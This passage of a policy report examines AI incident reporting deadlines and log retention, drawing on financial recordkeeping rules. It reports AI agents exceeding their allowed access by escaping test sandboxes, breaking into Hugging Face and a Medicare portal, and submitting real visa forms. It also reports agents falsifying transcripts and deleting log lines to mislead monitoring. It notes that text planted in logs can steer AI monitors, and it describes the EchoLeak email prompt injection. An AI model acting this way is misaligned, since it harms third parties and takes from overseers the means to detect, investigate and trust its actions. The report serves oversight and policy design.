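An inspection power is useful only if the agency has staff who understand the records. The SEC had about 4,200 employees in 2025, down from about 5,000. FinCEN has roughly 300 staff to handle millions of suspicious activity reports. The European Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025.

The AI Office oversees far fewer companies than the SEC, so its small size isn't necessarily a problem. But many of its staff work on research funding, industrial policy or other parts of the AI Act. Its total headcount matters less than how many staff can read an agent's logs and judge whether the agent evaded its controls.

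The states do not seem to have published how many staff will handle AI incident reports. California's portal belongs to its cybersecurity centre, whose staff should understand break-ins but may have less experience judging whether a model deceived its developer. Illinois can charge large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, according to Levi and colleagues, so its agency need not rely entirely on the state budget for specialists.

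Recruiting them may be harder than paying for them. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group now works at OES, but another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These three moves show that the state is recruiting from the same small group of people as the companies it oversees, though they are too few to establish a trend.

### What a quarterly log review would check

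A quarterly review of the incident log could be fairly simple. Suppose the developer from the invented case in the first section holds one on 7 April 2026 and assigns it to two employees who did not run the tests. The log for January to March has four entries.

| Date of event | What the log records | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | An agent used a password that an employee had left in a shared folder | Promised to remove all such passwords by 20 February |
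| 16 February | An agent tried to reach the internet through a misconfigured server, but the connection timed out | Closed the entry as a glitch |
| 2 March | Another agent reached the internet through the same server and copied a company's file | Notified the regulator on 15 March |
| 25 March | An agent deleted log lines that showed its own commands; staff noticed on 27 March | Treated it as a software bug |

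The reviewers first look for missed reports by comparing each entry with the legal definitions. They single out the deletion on 25 March because it may have been an attempt to deceive the developer's monitoring. Someone now has to decide whether it also showed an increased catastrophic risk, and write down the reasons. If it did, and the developer discovered the incident on 27 March, California's 15-day deadline runs until 11 April, so the developer can still report on time. A 72-hour deadline would already have passed, and an annual review in November would be too late for either deadline.

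Next they look for repeated causes. In the invented case, the February and March events involved the same server, but reviewers discovered this only at the annual review in November. They may also find that one team closes most of its entries as glitches, or that several agents exploited the same kind of mistake in different test environments.

They then check overdue fixes. According to the log, staff were to remove the passwords by 20 February. The reviewers open the shared folders themselves and find two passwords still there 46 days after the deadline. A manager must either remove them or explain in writing why the company accepts the risk.

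These checks can't find an incident that nobody logged. To find one, the reviewers need a random sample of raw records from test runs, just as an SEC examiner needs the support tickets. Suppose the company did 20,000 runs in the quarter, and the reviewers read the records of 200. If two contain an escape that should be in the log but isn't, the best estimate for the whole quarter is 200 missing entries. With so small a sample, the true number could be a few dozen or several hundred, but either would mean the log was badly incomplete.

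This company would have trouble drawing that sample, because it deletes raw logs after 30 days. On 7 April the reviewers could read only the runs since 8 March, apart from the logs an engineer had saved for the investigation. For reviewers to sample the whole quarter, the company would have to keep its raw logs for at least three months, plus the time the review takes.

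## Did the AI incidents of 2026 reach regulators, and how fast?

Authorities and victims learned of some AI incidents of 2026 within days and of others only after months. In the cases with known dates, most of the delay came before the developer knew of the incident, so a deadline that starts on discovery could not have shortened that part.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the agents should have had no access to the internet or to each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, they reached the internet anyway, used login details that others had left exposed online, and broke into Hugging Face. There they ran their own commands on 41 of the programs that process Hugging Face's datasets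 and copied four private collections of code.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, and they seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

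OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious scanning. Responders trace it to the hacking test but advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find signs of an administrator-level break-in on an internal server, take it offline and preserve its storage |
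| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests within six hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
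| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI took nine days to realise what its agents had done, and told Hugging Face the same day it did. The total in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* is therefore roughly right, but most of that time passed before OpenAI knew there was anything to report. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board.

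If OpenAI had been an exchange under Regulation SCI, the discovery on 5 July would probably have required an immediate call to the regulator and a written notice by 6 July, five days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The regulator might not have acted in time to prevent the break-in. But when Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, a regulator that already had OpenAI's notice could have asked whether the same agents were responsible, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to find out.

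Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company could describe the attack but could not identify the model that had carried it out. A victim's report can therefore reach the authorities before the developer's but lack the model's identity, which is the fact they most need.

### What the surviving records established

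OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker by comparing their records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its account as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It took them from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used and matched them with its own system logs. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says Hugging Face later corrected its account of the attack's duration, the data involved and the role of third parties. Those corrections support the case for staged notices, as in financial law, because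 a victim that waited until every detail was right would have reported the attack at least two weeks later.

OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote. The transcripts showed roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. OpenAI said it did not have enough time and computing power to reconstruct the action times. METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 actions. Most transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity, and METR believes it saw a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.

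The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence, making one command look like another in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out that agents had successfully edited or deleted logs elsewhere. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The federal advice to keep logs where agents cannot reach them is meant to prevent this kind of tampering.

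The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model lied but could not exclude the possibility. The investigators could not run the research model again because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI kept the weights, so a later investigator with more authority could still test the model.

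METR agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or how well OpenAI investigated it. Its review also did not cover the events of May. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any redaction that left out something important to its conclusions. As a result, outsiders have checked much of what the agents did in July, but they rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of what its employees knew and decided. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

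### Was it a critical safety incident?

In the LawAI commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the break-in against the definition of an incident that California, New York and Illinois share. The break-in caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, could apply.

This element requires that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The agents had got around their restrictions, but perhaps they had just tried everything that might solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had hidden anything. METR's findings about the falsified transcripts, published a month later, make this element much easier to establish. One agent also attached a harmless-sounding description to a malicious code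 change at Hugging Face, but that doesn't count because it was aimed at Hugging Face, not OpenAI.

The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents falsified transcripts because they wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read them. OpenAI could argue that a scorer only marks a test and does not monitor anything. But OpenAI's staff rely on the same transcripts to see what an agent did, so a false entry could mislead them whatever the agent's purpose.

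The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reads this as excluding the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills. Their reading is closer to the wording of the law.

The hardest element to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena note that the financial damage was limited, and that almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to raise the risk somewhat. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and hundreds of agents coordinated one in this case. Even so, the attack was far from causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could reasonably decide either way, so this element is a poor test of whether a developer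 should tell officials about an incident. Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a developer to already have the information that incident reports are supposed to produce.

California took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before METR published its findings, when the evidence of deception was weaker. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

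If the break-in had met the threshold, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, 15 days after the company made the connection. Two weeks before that date, California's officials could already read a public statement that OpenAI had chosen to publish. The company has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

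GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities, but the date of the notice does not appear to be public. If the EU Code of Practice covers models still in testing, its five-day deadline ended on 25 July.

### The Medicare portal and three other cases

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

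OpenAI found the case only because the Hugging Face break-in led it to review old test and training runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents released in the Australian parliament, reports that the review covered "billions" of runs and that OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August. The team emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September.

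The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the delay "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. His dates, 18 June and 10 September, give the widely quoted delay of 84 days, but the first is a US date and the second an Australian one. In Australian time the break-in took place early on 19 June, so the delay was 83 days.

The table below adds two Anthropic cases from earlier sections (the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the US visa applications). It also includes a May test in which Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies, according to a brief mention in *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life.

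| Case | Event | Developer detected it | First known notice | Time to detection | From detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to Services Australia | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | About 28 September | Early October, to the police | About 72 days | At least 3 days |
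| US visa forms (Anthropic) | Not known | Not known | 9 October, to the White House task force | Not known | Not known |
| Gemini test (Google) | May | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

In the first three cases, the developer's first known notice went to the organisation that its model had affected, not to a regulator. In Australia, that organisation was a government agency. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day, and they saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency reported the case to the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity, on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Even when a developer meets its deadline, its warning can be delayed by a week if it does not know whom to contact.

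### What a deadline would have changed

The next table applies four deadlines to the three cases with enough dates, counting from the day the developer detected the event. The deadlines come from Regulation SCI (24 hours), the US bank rule (36 hours), New York's AI law (72 hours) and California's (15 days). None of these rules required the notices in the last column.

| Case | 24 hours | 36 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | Actual notice |
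|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 21 July | 21 or 22 July | 23 July | 4 August | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | 13 August | 13 or 14 August | 15 August | 27 August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia tip | 29 September | 29 or 30 September | 1 October | 13 October | Early October |

A deadline would have made a substantial difference only in the Medicare case. Australia heard after 83 days. It would have heard after 55 days under a 24-hour deadline, 57 under a 72-hour deadline and 69 under California's 15-day deadline. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said that it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Regulation SCI, which requires notices in stages, would not have allowed this wait.

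In the Philadelphia case, a 24-hour deadline would have shortened the delay of about 75 or 80 days by a few days, and a 15-day deadline would not have shortened it at all. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI gave notice sooner than any of the four rules would have required.

Across the three cases, roughly 135 days passed before detection and at least 32 between detection and notice, so about four-fifths of the delay came before any of these deadlines would have started. Three cases are far too few for a reliable average, but they suggest that the choice between a 24-hour and a 72-hour deadline matters less than having some deadline, and much less than noticing the incident.

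Hours matter during an attack. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running a command on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Even if OpenAI had noticed the first command at once, a written notice 24 hours later would have come too late to prevent most of the damage. An immediate phone call to Hugging Face could have helped.

Only better monitoring could have shortened the longer part of these delays. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to check agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim about its own system in hindsight, and METR did not check it. OpenAI now also expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That change addresses a different failure, which occurred on 27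 June, when the monitoring worked but the responders let the test continue.

In the Medicare case, evidence of the break-in was in OpenAI's files for almost eight weeks before anyone looked for it. A random sample of a few hundred runs, like the one in the previous section's quarterly review, would almost certainly have missed one break-in among billions of runs. OpenAI had to search its whole archive, and if it had deleted the records after 30 days, Australia might never have learned of the break-in.

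### The cases nobody disclosed

All these cases are known because someone disclosed them. According to KQED, nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models have gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it. At least one case, which OpenAI had not disclosed, first became public through journalists. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

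The delays in the known cases may also be misleading. A company that discloses an incident may be more careful than one that stays silent, so typical notice could be slower than these dates suggest. But OpenAI searched for old incidents after the break-in at Hugging Face, and such a search naturally finds cases that took a long time to detect. Incidents that no developer ever detects have no detection time and cannot appear in the table.

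## Which financial record rules would suit AI incident logs, and which would not?

OpenAI found the June break-in at the Medicare portal only because it still had the records, which no American AI law required it to keep. Brokers must keep their records, but the rules they follow are designed for records written by people about similar trades. AI agents can tamper with their own logs and may do things nobody anticipated. Some financial rules would therefore suit AI even better than they suit finance, while others would need to be redesigned.

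| Feature of the financial rules | Would it suit AI incident logs? |
|---|---|
| Storage that reveals or prevents changes | Yes, and the need is greater than in finance |
| A fixed list of events to record | No, but a fixed list of data to save from every run could work |
| Retention for about five years | Yes for incident records and text logs of internal tests, no for most users' chats |
| Notice based on what managers know | Yes, if they only need to know what happened and not why |
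| A brief first notice with details later | Yes |
| Quarterly summaries of minor events | Yes, once someone defines "minor" |

### Storage that an agent cannot alter

Criminal law deters clerks from falsifying order tickets, but it doesn't deter software, so the storage system has to provide all the protection against falsified AI logs. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts.

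Rule 17a-4 lets brokers choose between write-once storage and an audit trail that logs every change. That choice would be too lenient for AI incident logs, because an AI agent with administrator access could change a record and then the audit trail, unless the trail is on a system the agent can't reach. A developer with such a system might as well store the log itself there.

EU law is looser. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't require tamper-proof logs, even for high-risk systems, and prescribes no format. The article recommends linking log entries so that later changes can be detected, and signing each entry with a digital key that the agent doesn't hold, so that the agent can't add invented ones. Its author is developing such a tool and so has an interest in the advice, but the method doesn't depend on any one product.

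If an agent writes its own log, it can disguise a command before the entry reaches the store, and even perfect storage will then preserve a false entry. The developer should therefore also record each action where it takes effect, for example on the server that carries out the command. If the agent's transcript shows a harmless command and the server received a different one, comparing the two records will reveal the difference. The October practices already advise developers to monitor the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, according to National Law Review.

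Stored logs can also create a security risk, because developers increasingly use AI models to search them, and an agent could use text in a log to instruct the model to ignore something. The federal agencies advise developers to treat the outputs they monitor as possible attacks on the monitor. A developer can limit the damage by denying the model internet access and permission to change files, and by having people check a sample of its findings.

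The reading model's summary shouldn't replace the original log either. CISA's August 2026 logging guide for federal agencies treats AI outputs as derived data, not as authoritative records of events, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026).

### Records of every run instead of a list of events

Rule 17a-4 can require a broker to keep every order ticket because the broker knows when a customer has placed an order, but an AI developer may not learn for months that an incident has occurred.

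For example, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government visa application form. According to Hoefer, the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Each probably looked like a completed exercise in the log. A rule requiring Anthropic to record "unauthorised contact with a government" would have had no effect until somebody noticed which website the model had used.

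An AI incident may also have no single moment that a rule could specify. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks against agents. The paper argues that an agent incident unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and uses of memory, so a report should describe the whole sequence. It also notes that agents combine tools, data and other agents as they work, and that the combination that leads to an incident may never have existed during testing.

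The law could instead list the data that developers must save from every run, even when nothing seems wrong. LaRoche (2026) criticises the American state laws for lacking such a list in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's logging rules for high-risk systems don't require specific fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or work that one agent hands to another. An attacker can use any of these to steer an agent.

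Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, suggest which data would be most useful for finding the cause of an incident. They divide causes into faults in the system, such as poor training data; circumstances, such as a malicious web page; and errors in the agent's work, such as misreading a request. In their analysis, a user's prompt can help identify only the circumstances. The model's written reasoning, its actions and basic details such as times and identifiers can help identify all three kinds of cause, so a legislature that wanted a short list of data to require could start with these.

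An AI agent's written reasoning can reveal a problem early, though it isn't conclusive evidence. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent's intentions often appear in its reasoning before it does anything visible.

Under this approach, a developer would save the same data from every run and open an incident record when someone recognised a problem. The record would then be based on data saved before anyone had a reason to shape it.

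### Six months, five years or the life of the model

Logs have to last long enough for someone to detect an incident, reinvestigate it with better tools and bring a legal claim. The table compares three periods.

| Period | Detecting an incident late | Reinvestigating with better tools | Bringing a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | Probably enough for the known 2026 cases, sometimes narrowly | Rarely possible | Often too short |
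| Five years | Enough in nearly all cases | Possible through several generations of models | Usually enough |
| Life of the model plus five years | Enough | Possible for as long as anyone uses the model | Enough in most cases |

The EU requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which would have covered the delays that TechRadar lists. The visa applications come closer to that limit. Anthropic told the White House about them on 9 October, so if the first one dates from the beginning of May, Anthropic took at most about 160 days to discover it. That would leave a margin of about three weeks.

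The known delays also make short retention periods look safer than they are, because a company that has deleted its logs will rarely discover an old incident. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may pass before anyone recognises an attack deliberately carried out in small steps, such as by adding a few misleading notes at a time to an agent's memory.

The US government has nonetheless moved towards shorter periods for its own computer logs. In 2021, after several agencies lacked the logs to investigate the SolarWinds hacking campaign, the White House budget office told agencies to keep important logs in active storage for 12 months and in cheaper "cold" storage for 18. In May 2026 it reduced this to six months of searchable logs and 12 months of retrievable ones, according to Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector*. The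 office said that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). This is a good reason to ask what each log is for, but it is weaker evidence about how long AI developers should keep logs, because they have much larger technical budgets than most agencies.

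Old logs become more useful as the tools for reading them improve. METR used an AI model to read the Hugging Face transcripts, and a better model might find something it missed. A developer that discovers a new trick can also search old logs for earlier uses of it. This benefit shrinks as companies retire the models involved, though their successors may behave the same way.

Legal claims can come years after an injury. California generally gives people two years to sue over a personal injury, and New York gives them three. The EU's new rules on defective products, which cover software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, allow three years from when the victim learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Claims under those rules must normally be brought within ten years of the product going on the market. Keeping logs for five years would cover most of these claims, but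 not one over an injury that comes to light in the eighth year.

The longest period in the table comes from New York's original RAISE Act, which applied it to safety test records. It makes sense for the same reason as the long period for swaps: questions about a model can arise at any time while people use it. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 and withdraws it in June 2028. Under a plain five-year rule, it could delete a test record from March 2027 in March 2032. Under the longer rule, it would have to keep the record until June 2033, five years after the withdrawal.

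However, some models have no clear lifetime. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so a retention period that starts when the company stops offering the model would never begin. The law could instead start the period when the developer last ran the model. Even then, the longer rule best suits weights, settings and test results, which describe the model itself. Logs record what the model did on a particular day, so a period of five years from that day is easier to administer.

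### What five years of text would cost

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agents, and each reads and writes 5 million tokens a day. A token is a short piece of text, averaging roughly 4 bytes in English.

> 30,000 agents × 5 million tokens × 4 bytes = 600 gigabytes a day
>
> 600 gigabytes × 1,826 days = about 1.1 petabytes in five years

A petabyte is a thousand terabytes. Suppose also that cloud storage costs $20 per terabyte per month for data the developer can read immediately, and $1 for an archive that takes hours to open. These figures are close to what large cloud providers charged in 2025. Once five years of logs have built up, the yearly bills would be as follows.

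| What the developer keeps | Volume | Storage cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Six months, all immediately readable | 110 terabytes | $26,000 |
| Five years, with only the latest six months immediately readable | 1,096 terabytes | $38,000 |
| Five years, all immediately readable | 1,096 terabytes | $263,000 |

A second copy would double these costs, and compression would reduce them. The volume could be much larger, especially in training. A billion training runs of 100,000 tokens each, for example, would add 400 terabytes. But even at ten times the assumed volume, the archived version would cost less than employing one senior engineer.

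Text is only a small part of what an investigator might want. Agents that use a web browser often work from screenshots. If each of the 30,000 agents took 1,000 screenshots a day at 200 kilobytes each, they would produce 6 terabytes a day, ten times as much as the text. Six months of screenshots would need as much storage as five years of text.

Saving test environments would take far more storage than saving model weights. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, so saving one copy a day would roughly quadruple the daily total for text alone. If every agent used a new virtual machine each day, saving all of them at 10 gigabytes each would take 300 terabytes a day, or 500 times as much as the text. A rule that required this would be absurd. Most of these machines start out identical, so the developer can instead save the instructions for building one and a list of what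 changed.

Finding anything in the archive would cost more than storing it. The agents in this example process 150 billion tokens a day. Even at the low price of ten cents per million tokens, having an AI model read everything once would cost $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year. That is more than 140 times the cost of keeping the text in the tiered archive. Reading a random 1% would cost about $55,000 a year.

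Businesses outside AI have a similar experience. Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* (2026) reports a Dynatrace survey of 450 senior IT managers at large enterprises, which spent an average of nearly $2.5 million a year on logging tools. Half of the organisations discarded or never collected an average of 86% of their logs. Dynatrace sells monitoring software and benefits if companies worry about missing logs. But the survey also suggests that the people who decide which logs to delete are often responsible for the budget and work in a different team from those who investigate break-ins, which could happen at any AI developer.

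### Privacy, theft and staff time

A retention rule for logs of internal tests would raise few privacy problems, but the same rule would be far more intrusive if it covered conversations with the public.

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of their articles. OpenAI normally removed a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. The order suspended that practice for a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the case, though it exempted business customers on certain contracts. OpenAI objected, stored the data separately and limited access to a small legal and security team.

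The duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In November the judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The order showed that people other than safety investigators may demand data once a company has it, and that a user's decision to delete a chat may then have little effect. However, it was not a safety rule, and its purpose was narrower than that of an incident log.

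European data protection law lets companies collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and requires them to delete it when that purpose ends. People can also ask for deletion, but a company may refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data. A retention period in EU law would therefore give developers a clear ground for refusing. The exception does not cover retention required by American law.

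Theft is a greater danger for AI incident logs than for most financial records. A stolen incident log reveals ways out of a test environment, prompts that defeated a model's safeguards and perhaps passwords that an agent found, while a stolen order ticket reveals one customer's trade. Logs from tests of biological or chemical knowledge may contain the dangerous answers. The experts who advised Pustozerova and colleagues also warned that attackers might target the reporting system.

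Some of this information becomes harmless with age. A software flaw that the developer repaired in 2026 will be of little use to a thief in 2031. But instructions for making a pathogen will still be dangerous then, so developers could move them from the ordinary log to offline storage, or destroy them once investigators no longer need them.

Staff time is a smaller obstacle. If two employees each read 100 agent runs a quarter and spent half an hour on each, the work would take 400 hours a year. That is more than the average broker spends on preserving records, but the average broker is far smaller than a frontier developer. The work would be hard to staff because few people can judge an agent's behaviour, and those people also build the agents.

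### Tiers, redaction and sealed copies

These costs are a reason to treat some records differently from others. CISA's guide separates logs that staff must be able to search immediately, logs that can sit in cheaper storage until needed, and evidence that nobody may alter. According to Federal News Network, the guide warns that keeping everything in expensive operational storage is "often unnecessary and unsustainable". Ezell and colleagues similarly propose that AI developers keep complete logs for a default period, and for longer if an investigation requires it or if agents do riskier work, such as making purchases or handling information about weapons. In 2025 Anthropic already stored most inputs and outputs for 30 days, but kept them for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules.

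Applied to a frontier developer, a tiered schedule might look like this.

| Material | Period | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Text logs of internal tests and training | Five years | Searchable for six months, then archived |
| Screenshots | Six months, or longer after an incident | Cheap storage |
| Incident records and their evidence | Five years after the investigation closes | Write-once, with restricted access |
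| Weights, settings and test results | Five years after the developer last runs the model | Encrypted and offline |
| Users' chats | The existing short period, or longer after a suspected incident | Separate from the test logs |

The schedule puts users' privacy ahead of the chance of detecting an old incident in their chats, so it will sometimes destroy evidence. Some customers already have agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic store none of their data by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. They suggest granting such agreements only under restrictive conditions, which could reduce misuse.

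Redacting a log allows more people to work with it, but can remove evidence of what caused the incident. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025, let an attacker email hidden instructions to a user of the company's Copilot assistant. When the assistant read the email, the instructions could lead it to reveal confidential data. If the contents of private emails were removed from the log, an investigator would see the leak but not the instructions. The developer should therefore keep a complete original and give most readers a redacted copy.

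Encryption can protect the original. The developer could split the key between itself and an outside auditor, so that neither could open the file alone. A thief who copied the storage could not read it, and an employee could not secretly browse old chats. If each user's data had its own key, the developer could fulfill a deletion request even in write-once storage by destroying that key, which would leave the data in place but unreadable.

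However, nobody can search a sealed file for an incident they don't know about, so the developer would have to scan logs before sealing them, or open a random sample at intervals with the auditor present. If the developer lost the key, it could no longer read the evidence, so a regulator would need occasional proof that the files still open.

Access controls would also need to cover the regulator. It could inspect the most sensitive logs at the developer's offices and take away only its notes. Ezell and colleagues propose similar on-site access for investigators who need to test a model.

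### When notice should be due

The SEC's trigger for notices, a "reasonable basis to conclude" that an event has occurred, would work for AI if the event is easy to recognise. A developer can often establish within hours that an agent contacted an outside server without permission. It may take weeks of experiments to explain why the agent did so, and whether the event increased the risk of a catastrophe may remain a matter of opinion. The law should therefore count the deadline from when the developer has a reasonable basis to conclude that an agent crossed a limit and reached someone else's system. Adding FINRA's phrase "reasonably should have concluded" would stop the developer from postponing that judgement.

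The first notice could state only which model was involved, when the event seems to have happened, which outside systems the agent reached and whether any agents are still running. Participants at NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A phone call would suit a failure that fast better than a form.

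Later reports should include findings from the logs. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact versions of the model and system, the settings investigators need to repeat the run, and the tools the agent could use. Regulators should expect corrections, because even the order of events may be uncertain at first. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that when agents work on many machines at once, the machines' clocks may disagree.

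Minor events could go into quarterly summaries, as they do under Regulation SCI, but an AI developer would have to group them. If each of the 30,000 agents in the example ran into one blocked connection a day, the developer would record about 2.7 million in a quarter. A regulator would learn more from a table than from a list that long. The table could give the number of attempts of each type, the change since the previous quarter and one example in full. A sudden rise in one type might show that a new model probes its limits more often than the old one did.

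Someone also has to decide which events are minor. NIST, NSA and CISA advise each developer to set its own severity scores, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, the law could provide that an event that reaches an outside system is never minor. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and events during training, evaluation and internal use. The summaries would cover these without a separate notice for each.

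A legislature could send the summaries to an office with no power to issue fines, and the urgent notices of serious incidents to one that has it. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because fear of fines discourages the reports that learning requires.

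## Would legal exposure lead developers to write less down?

Lawsuits and prosecutions, as well as fines, give a developer reason to keep its records vague. Hoefer warns that plaintiffs and prosecutors can use a frank incident record to show what a company knew and when. In the invented case from the first section, the company whose file the agent copied could sue the developer for negligence, but it would have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable care. Its best evidence would probably be the log entry of 16 February, in which an engineer dismissed an earlier attempt through the same server as a glitch.

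An engineer who foresees such a lawsuit may raise the problem by phone, record the bare facts without an opinion, or ask a lawyer to take over the investigation. Section 1519 would not stop her, because it doesn't require anyone to write records.

Google did something similar for years. In the US government's antitrust case over Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that the company deleted internal chats after 24 hours unless employees chose to save them. It had also trained staff to avoid words that might look bad in court. The judge in a separate case brought by Epic Games told jurors they could assume that the deleted chats would have hurt Google. Google lost both cases. They concerned competition, not safety, but they show that a large technology company can change how its employees write to leave less evidence.

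### The critics and the reply

The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed a national database of AI incidents. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that reporting could open companies to lawsuits, and that such a policy would then be unlikely to succeed. He also expects sweeping requirements to produce a lot of information of little use, and prefers to focus on critical incidents that involve specific capabilities.

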